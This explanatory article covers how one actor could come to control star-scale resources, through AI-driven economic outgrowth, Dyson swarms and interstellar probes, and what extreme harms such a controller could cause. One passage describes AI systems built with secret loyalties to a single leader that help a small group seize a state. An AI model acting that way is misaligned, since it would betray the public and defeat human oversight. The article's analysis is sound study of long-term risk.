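# Governing actors with astronomical-scale resources

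## What astronomical-scale resources are and why their control matters

Astronomical-scale resources are stocks of matter, energy or computing power on the scale of a star's output or more. Nobody holds any today. A small literature, mostly philosophy and speculative engineering, covers what would happen if somebody did, and how a civilisation could keep the holder from doing harm that no present state could do. A "controller" is whoever or whatever decides what happens to a stock of resources, and could be a person, a group, a state or an AI system.

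### The scale

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so the Sun's output is roughly twenty trillion times what civilisation consumes. The physicist Freeman Dyson made this comparison in 1960. *On the resolution of a weak Fermi paradox* (2021) recounts that he put humanity's power use at 4 × 10^12 watts and a Sun-like star's output at 4 × 10^26 watts, and reasoned that a civilisation wanting all of that output would have to build a thin shell around its star. A rigid shell would be unstable, so later writers usually picture a Dyson swarm, which is made up of many separate collectors that surround a star and capture much of its energy.

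Human energy use has grown about fivefold since Dyson wrote. At that pace, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,200 years. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the worry is less about ordinary growth than about a jump, in which machines that build more machines quickly take over the solar system's unclaimed material. The essay *How to make the future better* gives a billionfold increase in energy as an example of what a single country or company might gain this way, and warns that a temporary technological lead could become permanent material superiority. That figure is about right, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

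Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, according to *A Map of the Universe*, and the observable universe has about 6 × 10^22. Most of these are permanently out of reach because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything leaving Earth now to catch them. Astronomers call the boundary of what we can reach an event horizon and give its distance as a redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. *A Map of the Universe* puts the boundary at a redshift of 1.69, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at about 1.8. A radio signal from Earth could eventually pass the roughly 2 × 10^21 stars inside it, or about one in thirty of those in the observable universe. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calls the region that people could still influence the "affectable universe".

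*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how far a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and argues that humanity could probably do so in the foreseeable future. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, the paper counts 116 million reachable galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent, and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. Roughly doubling the speed therefore multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than thirty, which gives rival settlers a strong reason to race.

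These numbers are not equally certain. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output. The star counts are estimates that could be off by a factor of a few, and the event horizon follows from standard cosmology. The claims that anyone could build a Dyson swarm, or fly at 99 per cent of the speed of light and stop at the other end, are exploratory engineering. They depend on certain technological assumptions, including improved automation, according to *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

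### From energy to minds

Energy matters in this debate largely because it can run computers. Most later writers repeat figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which used an estimate that one star could power 10^42 operations per second, given advanced molecular nanotechnology and a planet-sized computer. Bostrom put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second or less, which gives 10^25 minds per star. He counted about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, for a total of 10^38 minds running at once.

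The figure of 10^42 came from an unpublished manuscript, and the estimates of the brain's processing power are rough. A cruder check uses energy instead. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Sun's output could power about 2 × 10^25 brains, which is close to Bostrom's number. His estimate therefore requires a great many computers about as energy-efficient as a brain. Such efficiency is possible, since brains achieve it, but nobody has shown that so many of these computers could be built.

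Philosophers dispute whether a computation can feel anything. Bostrom assumed that a simulated mind could have experiences like ours, while others, including David Pearce, deny that digital sentience is possible. To allow for this objection, Bostrom also made an estimate that counted only biological people. At ten billion per star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them. That is lower than his estimate for digital minds by a factor of 10^15, but still ten trillion times today's population. Even if computers cannot feel, a star-sized one could still be used to design weapons or plan a conquest.

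Bostrom argued that every second of delay in settling space forgoes the potential for some 10^29 human lives, or 10^13 if only biological lives are counted. He nonetheless concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human choices could bring settlement forward by years or decades, so a small change in the chance that settlement happens at all outweighs any change in its date. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. The argument depends on a moral theory that adds up welfare across people and does not discount the future. Bostrom concedes that someone who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, has to weigh safety against speed, because those people may die before the benefits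 arrive.

*Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that later authors typically use the phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion rather than of delay. Expansion could be flawed if whoever controls the resources uses them badly. Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living, and called the assumption weak because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would likely also be able to provide decent conditions. But it might not be willing to. The same 10^42 operations per second could run happy minds or tormented ones, so whoever controls the resources determines whether they produce a gain or a loss on that scale.

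### What could go wrong, and who could do it

In this literature, extreme harm means an outcome that destroys a civilisation's future or creates suffering on an astronomical scale. The first kind is close to what Bostrom calls an existential risk, one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Risks of the second kind are called s-risks, and they involve vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. An s-risk does not require extinction, since one controller could cause suffering on that scale in one star system while the neighbours flourished.

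A galactic existential risk is an event that could destroy the long-term potential of a civilisation, however many star systems it has settled. Spreading out is the usual remedy for existential risk, because an asteroid that destroys one planet leaves the others alone, but it would not protect against a galactic risk. The standard example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists do not know whether anyone could set it off.

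These scenarios assume a future with superintelligence and technological maturity. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Technological maturity means the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly every technology that physics allows. Much of the literature makes these assumptions with little argument.

The usual vehicle for expansion is the self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to another star system and builds copies of itself there. Each copy does the same, so the number of probes grows exponentially. Starting from one probe, 38 doublings would produce more probes than the galaxy has stars, and nearly all the time would be spent travelling. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) cites estimates as short as ten million years for exploring the whole galaxy,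 while *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years. These times are all short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. The 2011 paper cites life as proof that matter can organise its own copying, but says little about how to engineer it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) judges large-scale probes, as opposed to microscopic ones, to be nearly within human capacity. The 2019 paper raises the possibility that copying errors would build up over generations and change how the probes behave, while the 2025 paper argues that well-protected instructions would prevent this. The disagreement matters for governance because a rule written into the first probe is of little use if later copies lose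 it.

### The singleton

If one controller prevailed, the result would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

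A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code whose followers favour one another so reliably that everyone else benefits from joining. It can be internally diverse. All these forms can solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers cannot. Bostrom lists arms races, a scramble for space that uses up the resources being fought over, one party's seizure of a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressure towards bad outcomes.

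But he also raises an objection that bears on every later proposal, that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A failing state on Earth has neighbours that may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it in these ways, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last for ever. Creating a singleton by force would also be dangerous if rival powers could fight back.

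Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He cited the long trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and the chance that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology would give one party a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. The historical trend is weak evidence because it took place on one planet, where messages and armies could always cross the distances involved.

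### How the question took shape

Bostrom's two papers framed the matter as one of survival and coordination. The worry that expansion itself might be dangerous came later. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres argued that a settled galaxy would be a place of constant conflict, and in 2019 Bostrom argued that some technologies might devastate civilisation by default unless states acquired much stronger powers to monitor and intervene. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) extended this idea to the galaxy, arguing that with enough independent actors and enough time, one of them would almost inevitably set off a galactic existential risk unless a very effective system of governance stopped it. This claim is now called the vulnerable universe hypothesis, and Stone published a survey of possible remedies in 2026.

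Concrete proposals were published that summer. In July the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and it comes with a supplement on governing space. In August the research organisation Forethought took up an idea from that supplement in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligence to enforce a short list of prohibitions at its destination. Bostrom had imagined something similar in 2005, a machine singleton that guaranteed security in the background and was hardly noticed by the inhabitants.

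### Four parts of the problem

Any such scheme needs rules and ways to detect breaches, enforce the rules, and select the controllers. The kind of evidence differs for each.

The rules specify which acts, holdings or kinds of expansion are forbidden. Physics could in principle show which acts are dangerous, but it has not yet done so for vacuum decay, for example. Present institutions offer a partial analogy. *Space governance*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Outer Space Treaty has been in force since 1967, whereas the Moon Agreement of 1979, which set fairly demanding rules on natural resources, failed to win over the biggest space powers. States seem more willing to accept general principles than limits on what they may own. 80,000 Hours suggests that agreement might be easier on very distant questions, where no nation expects to benefit, but admits that this may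 not hold up in practice.

Physics makes very large structures easier to detect. A swarm that captures a star's output must release that energy as heat, which a distant observer could detect. Physics helps much less with finding out what a computer is computing. The closest working precedents are the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia cut their strategic nuclear weapons, but each side knew roughly what to look for and where.

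Physics limits enforcement more than any other part of governance at this scale. No message or fleet can travel faster than light, and the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. A government in the Milky Way would learn of a crime in Andromeda millions of years later and need millions more to respond. Whether local enforcers could do better is debatable, since the arguments concern machines that nobody has built.

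Only political history and moral argument, not physics, can guide the choice of who controls these resources. 80,000 Hours cites the United States Constitution, which has survived a more than hundredfold growth in population, as a sign that founding documents can shape what follows. But the Constitution is less than two and a half centuries old, and arrangements for governing space might last for billions of years. The literature uses "lock-in" for a state of affairs that becomes permanent or nearly impossible to reverse. If the first wave of probes fixes who governs most of the places anyone will ever settle, there may be only one chance to choose. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, and that fewer than five of them study it with the very long term in mind.

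## How one actor could come to hold most of the resources

In the usual account, one actor could come to hold a star's worth of resources by starting with a lead in AI on Earth. AI systems speed up its research, and the new technology lets it build automated factories that build more factories. Its economy outgrows everyone else's. It then captures most of the solar energy in space and uses that energy to launch probes to other stars. Growth models support the economic steps, and engineering calculations support the capture of sunlight and the launches. The claim that one actor would complete every step first is conjecture.

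### A lead in AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This difference hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's pace. They expect the quickest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress wherever experiments are slow or expensive. New kinds of factory probably need a lot of physical testing, so industry could lag well behind software.

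If progress ran at ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be equal to a five-year lead today. People would also have less time to react. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the past century had run ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. They list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence and races to grab resources beyond Earth among the main dangers of such a period. To keep power from concentrating, they propose spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They also want governments to start on a legal framework for property claims in space now, and think that agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them begins before the rapid progress does.

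### How a lead in output could grow

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same, so a country with 60 per cent of world output still has 60 per cent a century later.

Today, a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work of humans. Extra output could then pay for more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. The growth rate would rise as the economy grew, a pattern known as superexponential growth.

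Davidson uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. The growth rate equals k times output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, starts with 40. The two sides do not trade with each other, and k is 0.001 per unit of output per year. The leader then initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the rest of the world at 4 per cent.

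| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The rest of the world's output almost triples, but its share still falls below 1 per cent. If both sides had grown at a constant 5 per cent, each would have roughly doubled in 15 years and the shares would have stayed at 60 and 40.

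The equation gives infinite output before the end of year 17, so something must limit growth before then, and the leader's final share depends heavily on that limit. In this example, the leader reaches any given growth rate about eight years before the rest. If no economy can ever double faster than once a year, the leader's output doubles annually for those eight years, and it finishes with 99.7 per cent of total output. If the ceiling is one doubling per decade, the leader finishes with only 64 per cent. Davidson likewise concludes that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He finds it plausible that mature technology could double output in weeks, but notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

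The idea has some historical support. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, pointed out that growth in world output has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. For most of that time, higher output supported a larger population, which supplied more labour and ideas. This link broke when richer societies began having fewer children. AGI would in effect restore it if machines can replace workers across the whole economy.

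### Trade and copying

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, they would have three times its output and would outgrow it. A country or bloc that wants to outgrow the rest of the world therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (He is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a quarter would be 200 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

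No country makes everything it needs, however, and advanced chips depend on firms in many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It might also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

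Davidson takes the copying of technology more seriously. Followers can imitate what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States. Rivals can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether it would.

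A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to decline once AI systems do all the sensitive research, because no human will know the secrets well enough to leak them. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The commenter may be right about research secrets, but buyers could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

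A small group that had seized the state might be more willing than a democracy to shut out allies and make the country poorer for the sake of dominance. In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could make such coups much easier. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but a group whose AI systems did those jobs would not need them. Developers could make those systems loyal to one leader, or give them secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Forethought adds that a group with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy could block the sales through which technology spreads.

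Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would hold back for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 equal partners can outgrow 49 outsiders, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. He doubts this fear would stop a bloc united by an ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away.

A single company would have a harder time. Davidson supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If rivals would catch up in nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. He originally expected capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if nobody else's capital grew. He later came to think that faster doubling was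 more likely, and he calls success unlikely but plausible.

### Capturing the Sun's energy

Davidson's second argument is that space could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, the leader stops growing once it reaches the limits of technology, and the others can catch up. But a country that had 90 per cent of world output when it took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep that share after growth ended. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources. Other countries might foresee the danger and insist on their share, but the first to arrive might be able to take everything.

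Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an actor could build a Dyson swarm out of the planet Mercury. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. These power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors send energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. The calculation assumes that:

- a third of the sunlight collected reaches Mercury as usable energy
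- a tenth of that energy goes into throwing material off the planet
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in just over 31 years, and they remove most of the mass in the last four. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would make a layer of metal half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than large mirrors need to be.

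The main difficulty in dismantling Mercury is automation, not energy. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun puts out in 80 minutes. The paper simply assumes that machines can do any task that people can, and it leaves open how the builders would cool the planet's hot core. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figures. If machines can mine, build and expand without human labour, a few cycles are enough to dismantle the planet. Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life across the universe*, calls dismantling a planet the conservative assumption, compared with the more daring one that future materials will be so good that nobody needs to.

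Because most of the growth comes so late, a small head start could turn into a large lead. This worries Jordan Stone, who divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages:

1. Control of Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines.
2. Control of the solar system, through a Dyson swarm.
3. Control of the galaxy, through interstellar probes.

If nobody wins one stage, the competition moves on to the next. Stone guesses that about 70 per cent of the long-term future depends on the first stage, 30 per cent on the second and almost nothing on the third. Stone estimates that the leader's collector area would grow about eightyfold in four years during the second stage, so a rival who started four years late would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. Large states could afford this, but Stone doubts that they could build and launch the hardware in time.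 The leader might also shade its rivals' collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. Stone expects a determined builder to need 20 to 60 years to build a full swarm, but has conceded that this range is a personal opinion based partly on unpublished modelling.

In a comment on the three-stage model, Davidson doubted that the second stage adds much. He guessed that economies have so much room to grow on Earth that one of them would gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space, though he said he could be wrong. The example above supports his guess, because the world economy has grown only about sixtyfold by the time the leader has 98 per cent of output. If energy use grew at the same rate, humanity would still use less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

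Stone replied that space might favour the first mover in ways that Earth does not. The leader might be able to block other countries' access, or reach the best resources first and defend them. Growth on Earth might also slow while growth in space continued. Another commenter thought a long head start unlikely, because anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and no faction with that technology would sit idle for a year while its rivals expanded. If Davidson is right, growth on Earth decides who wins, and expansion into space mainly makes that victory permanent.

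### Keeping rivals on Earth

A country that reached space first might try to stop others from following. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether it could do so by filling low orbits with debris. The expected number of fatal collisions for a departing rocket is nσvT, where n is the density of the debris, σ the rocket's cross-section, v the relative speed and T the time spent in the danger zone. A rocket crosses that zone in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays in it for years. At present, debris would destroy about one departing rocket in two million. Even if colliding satellites produced enough fragments to raise the expected number of fatal collisions 500,000-fold, 78 per cent of rockets would still get through.

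An actor trying to stop other countries' ordinary rockets with orbital debris would need about a million tons of it, in fragments of the most harmful size and at the most harmful altitudes. That is nearly 70 times the mass of everything humans now have in orbit. The actor would have to keep replacing fragments as they fell back to Earth, and other countries could shield their rockets. Launching so much material quickly or in secret would also be hard.

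Debris therefore looks like a poor way to keep rivals on Earth, although Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* allows that much better methods may exist. Armed forces have very likely thought about how to hit long-range missiles as they climb, and rockets bound for space are vulnerable in the same way. Open attacks would break with past restraint. According to *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has yet used a destructive anti-satellite weapon against another country's space system, although Russia has been accused of developing a nuclear one.

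A leader might not need weapons to keep rivals out if they could not afford to follow. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a market dominated by a few firms, where newcomers struggle to raise enough capital to develop rockets. But it finds that China is able and willing to invest on the necessary scale, so cost alone would not keep out the most likely rival.

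### Launching the probes

With a Dyson swarm, the launches could be quick. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power, and that fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, transfer half of that power to the probes. The probes carry rockets only to brake on arrival. To allow for collisions with dust, the plan is to send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest.

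| Braking rocket | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Number of probes | Launch time with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time with a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The replicator is the part of the probe that builds copies after arrival, and its weight determines whether the estimate comes out in hours or millennia. The paper arrives at 30 grams by analogy with living things, since a one-gram acorn contains all it needs to build an oak. The 500-ton figure comes from a detailed 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself. The six-hour estimate depends on a replicator about 17 million times lighter than that design.

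Braking is the other weak point. A fission rocket would need more mass than Jupiter to stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light, so the fastest expansion requires antimatter rockets. According to the paper, its assumptions about fission may be too generous even for slower probes, and dust within the Milky Way may rule out direct launches from the solar system. The probes would then need staging posts outside the galaxy.

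Over long distances, a faster probe can beat one that launched earlier, unless the first mover can stop its rivals from launching. If one probe left for Andromeda at 80 per cent of the speed of light, a rival at 99 per cent could leave 600,000 years later and still arrive at about the same time. Even on a journey of 100 light-years, the faster probe would make up a 24-year delay. For this reason, Stone argues that an actor that wants to conquer the galaxy should take the Sun first. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could send more and faster probes, and could also block the laser beams that rivals were using to push a probe towards another star or slow it down on arrival.

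### What rivals could do

The outgrowth argument leaves out military responses by design. This is a large omission because rivals would have strong reasons to act early. In the example above, the leader still has less than 70 per cent of output after ten years, and the rest of the world remains a serious opponent. About three-quarters of the leader's gain in share comes after that point. A country with nuclear weapons does not need half the world's output to threaten the leader's factories. The leader might deter an attack or promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but its rivals would have to believe the promise before they knew how much stronger the leader would become.

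They would also have to notice what was happening. Nobody could hide the dismantling of Mercury, but a smaller project might escape attention at first. Stone suggests that a builder could pose as an asteroid-mining company, work on the far side of the Sun, or turn its thin collectors edge-on to Earth. Stone gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then only briefly. One critic replied that most of the technology does not exist yet, and that developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be easy to notice.

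An actor building a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, may not need to hide the work. Companies are already raising money to mine asteroids, American law lets them keep what they extract, and solar-powered spacecraft already orbit the Sun. The Outer Space Treaty forbids national claims of sovereignty in space, but Stone argues that every step towards a swarm has a legal precedent. Other countries could watch the early stages and have no agreed reason to object.

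## How the holder of vast resources could cause extreme harm

Whether other countries should object to a Dyson swarm depends on what its owner could do with the energy. Some harms would stay inside the owner's territory, such as the torment of minds running on its own computers. Others would spread to people with no connection to the owner, such as a physical catastrophe that expands at nearly the speed of light.

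Harm confined to one territory and harm that spreads call for different safeguards. Forethought points out that if space favours defenders, the rest of the universe may be unable to stop suffering in one star system, even if everybody knows about it. Protection against confined harm therefore has to work from inside the territory. Harm that spreads gives every neighbour a reason to act, but protection has to be in place beforehand because there may be nobody left to respond.

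### What a billionth of the Sun could do

Suppose a controller devotes a billionth of the Sun's output to running digital minds. That is 3.8 × 10^17 watts, about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. If each mind used 20 watts, as a human brain does, that power could run about 1.9 × 10^16 minds, roughly two million times today's human population.

The calculation assumes that digital minds can suffer and that they run as efficiently as brains. The first assumption matters much more, because if digital minds feel nothing, no number of them can suffer. If the second is wrong and each mind needs a thousand times as much power as a brain, the controller could still run about two thousand times as many minds as there are people alive.

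Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for 30 years on average, they lived three trillion years in total, and the minds in the example would live that many years in about an hour and a half. The suffering in an s-risk has to exceed that of animals as well as people, so the computers would have to run for longer, but stars last for billions of years.

### Cruelty and ideology

A controller might cause suffering because it wants to. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* describes two such motives. Sadists enjoy hurting others, and fanatics may think it morally good to punish wrongdoers with extreme suffering, where "wrongdoers" can mean everyone outside the ideology. (Proposals for choosing controllers try to screen out malevolent personalities.)

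Cruelty on Earth is limited in practice because it takes guards and prisons, guards can refuse orders, and victims eventually die. A controller with digital victims would need no human guards and could copy or restart its victims. It would need only a tiny fraction of a star's resources, so capping the size of holdings would do little to prevent this harm.

Ideology has the worse historical record. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that ideological fanaticism did much to cause eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, among them the Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the crimes of Stalin's and Mao's governments. It describes fanatics as certain of their beliefs, inclined to divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willing to use any means, including brutal violence. Although this count shows that fanaticism usually accompanies the largest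 atrocities, we can't infer from it how often fanatics who gain power commit one.

People can cause mass death without wanting anyone to suffer. In the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, officials took grain from starving villages to meet targets and hid the shortages from their superiors. An actor that controlled a star's resources could make the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale, even if its plan was kind.

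An actor with vast resources could cause extreme harm without creating any digital minds. Suppose it loves wild nature and fills a Dyson swarm with nature reserves. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the swarm could light two billion Earths' worth of wilderness. If animals there suffer as much from hunger, disease and predation as wild animals do on Earth, the reserves would produce as much suffering in one year as Earth would in two billion. Animals have existed on Earth for only about 600 million years, so this would be more suffering than Earth has produced in its entire history.

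### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the usual comparison for suffering that nobody wants. Farmers are trying to produce cheap meat, and the animals suffer as a side effect. Most buyers dislike this, but few pay to avoid it. A controller with a great deal of computing power might similarly cause digital minds to suffer while pursuing some other goal.

For example, a government might want to know how ten billion people would respond to each of a thousand policies, and simulate every case in detail. At 20 watts each, the ten trillion simulated people would need 2 × 10^14 watts, which is ten times humanity's present power use but only about half a trillionth of the Sun's output. If the simulations were detailed enough to have feelings, testing a policy that caused a famine could starve up to ten billion of them. A general could run similar simulations to predict an enemy's behaviour,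 and a company could use digital minds as workers.

Useful computation could cause extreme suffering only if digital minds can suffer, the work involves such minds, and the controller either overlooks the suffering or decides not to spend the resources to avoid it. Useful work may not require feeling at all, just as a computer can forecast rain without producing any. But nobody knows which computations produce feelings, so a controller could cause enormous suffering while sincerely believing that its machines were unconscious.

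If the controller did know about the suffering, it might be able to avoid it using only a small share of its resources. It could redesign the minds or use a cruder simulation, and even slight concern might lead it to give up one per cent of its computing power. Factory farming is evidence against relying on this, because people with some concern for animals still buy the cheaper meat. But a controller with a whole star would have far more to spare than a family buying food.

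### Threats and war

A controller who doesn't want suffering for its own sake might still create it to coerce someone who wants to prevent it. Suppose Alba wants ten star systems that belong to Boreas, and knows that Boreas cares about digital minds. Alba threatens to torment 10^16 of them unless Boreas hands over the systems. Boreas could give in, but Alba would then learn that threats work. If Boreas refuses, Alba has to carry out the threat or lose credibility.

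Distance makes such a bargain more dangerous. If the two are 50 light-years apart, an answer takes a century to arrive. Alba might therefore program machines to carry out the threat automatically, and a lost message could then set them off.

But distance also makes the threat less useful. In discussing trade between distant civilisations, Forethought notes that computers running different kinds of minds would probably look much the same from space. So Boreas could not easily tell whether Alba had kept its word, which gives Alba less reason to keep it. Boreas could also commit never to give in, which would make the threat pointless if Alba believed it.

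War requires more energy than a threat, but little compared with a star's output. One kilogram moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130 million tons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A thousand tons at that speed would strike a planet with roughly the energy of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A controller with a billionth of the Sun's output could supply this energy in 17 days if it wasted none.

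Projectiles are a much greater danger to a civilisation that lives on planets than to one that lives in scattered space habitats, because a planet cannot dodge, while small random changes of course would make a habitat very hard to hit from light-years away. In either case, the attacker has to destroy its targets one at a time, so killing an entire galactic civilisation this way would take millions of attacks.

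### Racing for territory

Settlers could waste much of the universe without hurting anyone. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models expansion as a wave of "seeds" that fly to new stars, grow into colonies and launch their own seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, the first to arrive gets everything. In the long run, only settlers who keep up the highest sustainable average speed stay at the front of the wave.

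Suppose the stars are ten light-years apart and two groups travel between them at half the speed of light. One group spends 100 years at each star before moving on, while the other spends 1,000 years building somewhere pleasant to live.

| | Hasty group | Patient group |
|---|---|---|
| Years per step (stay plus flight) | 120 | 1,020 |
| Distance covered in 10,000 years | 833 light-years | 98 light-years |
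| Relative volume of space reached | 614 | 1 |

The hasty group gets almost everything, whatever the settlers' original mix of preferences. Hanson therefore thinks it possible to predict which stars settlers at the frontier will settle, how long they will stay, and how many seeds they will launch at what speed, without knowing much about their technology or tastes.

Such a race rewards waste because the last small gain in speed takes so much energy. Accelerating a probe to 99.9 rather than 99 per cent of the speed of light takes three and a half times as much energy and saves about 9,000 years on a journey of a million light-years. That saving is trivial for a lone settler, because galaxies last for billions of years, but in a race it determines who owns the destination. Competitors might therefore burn most of what they hold to seize more. Hanson's title, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", refers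 to this.

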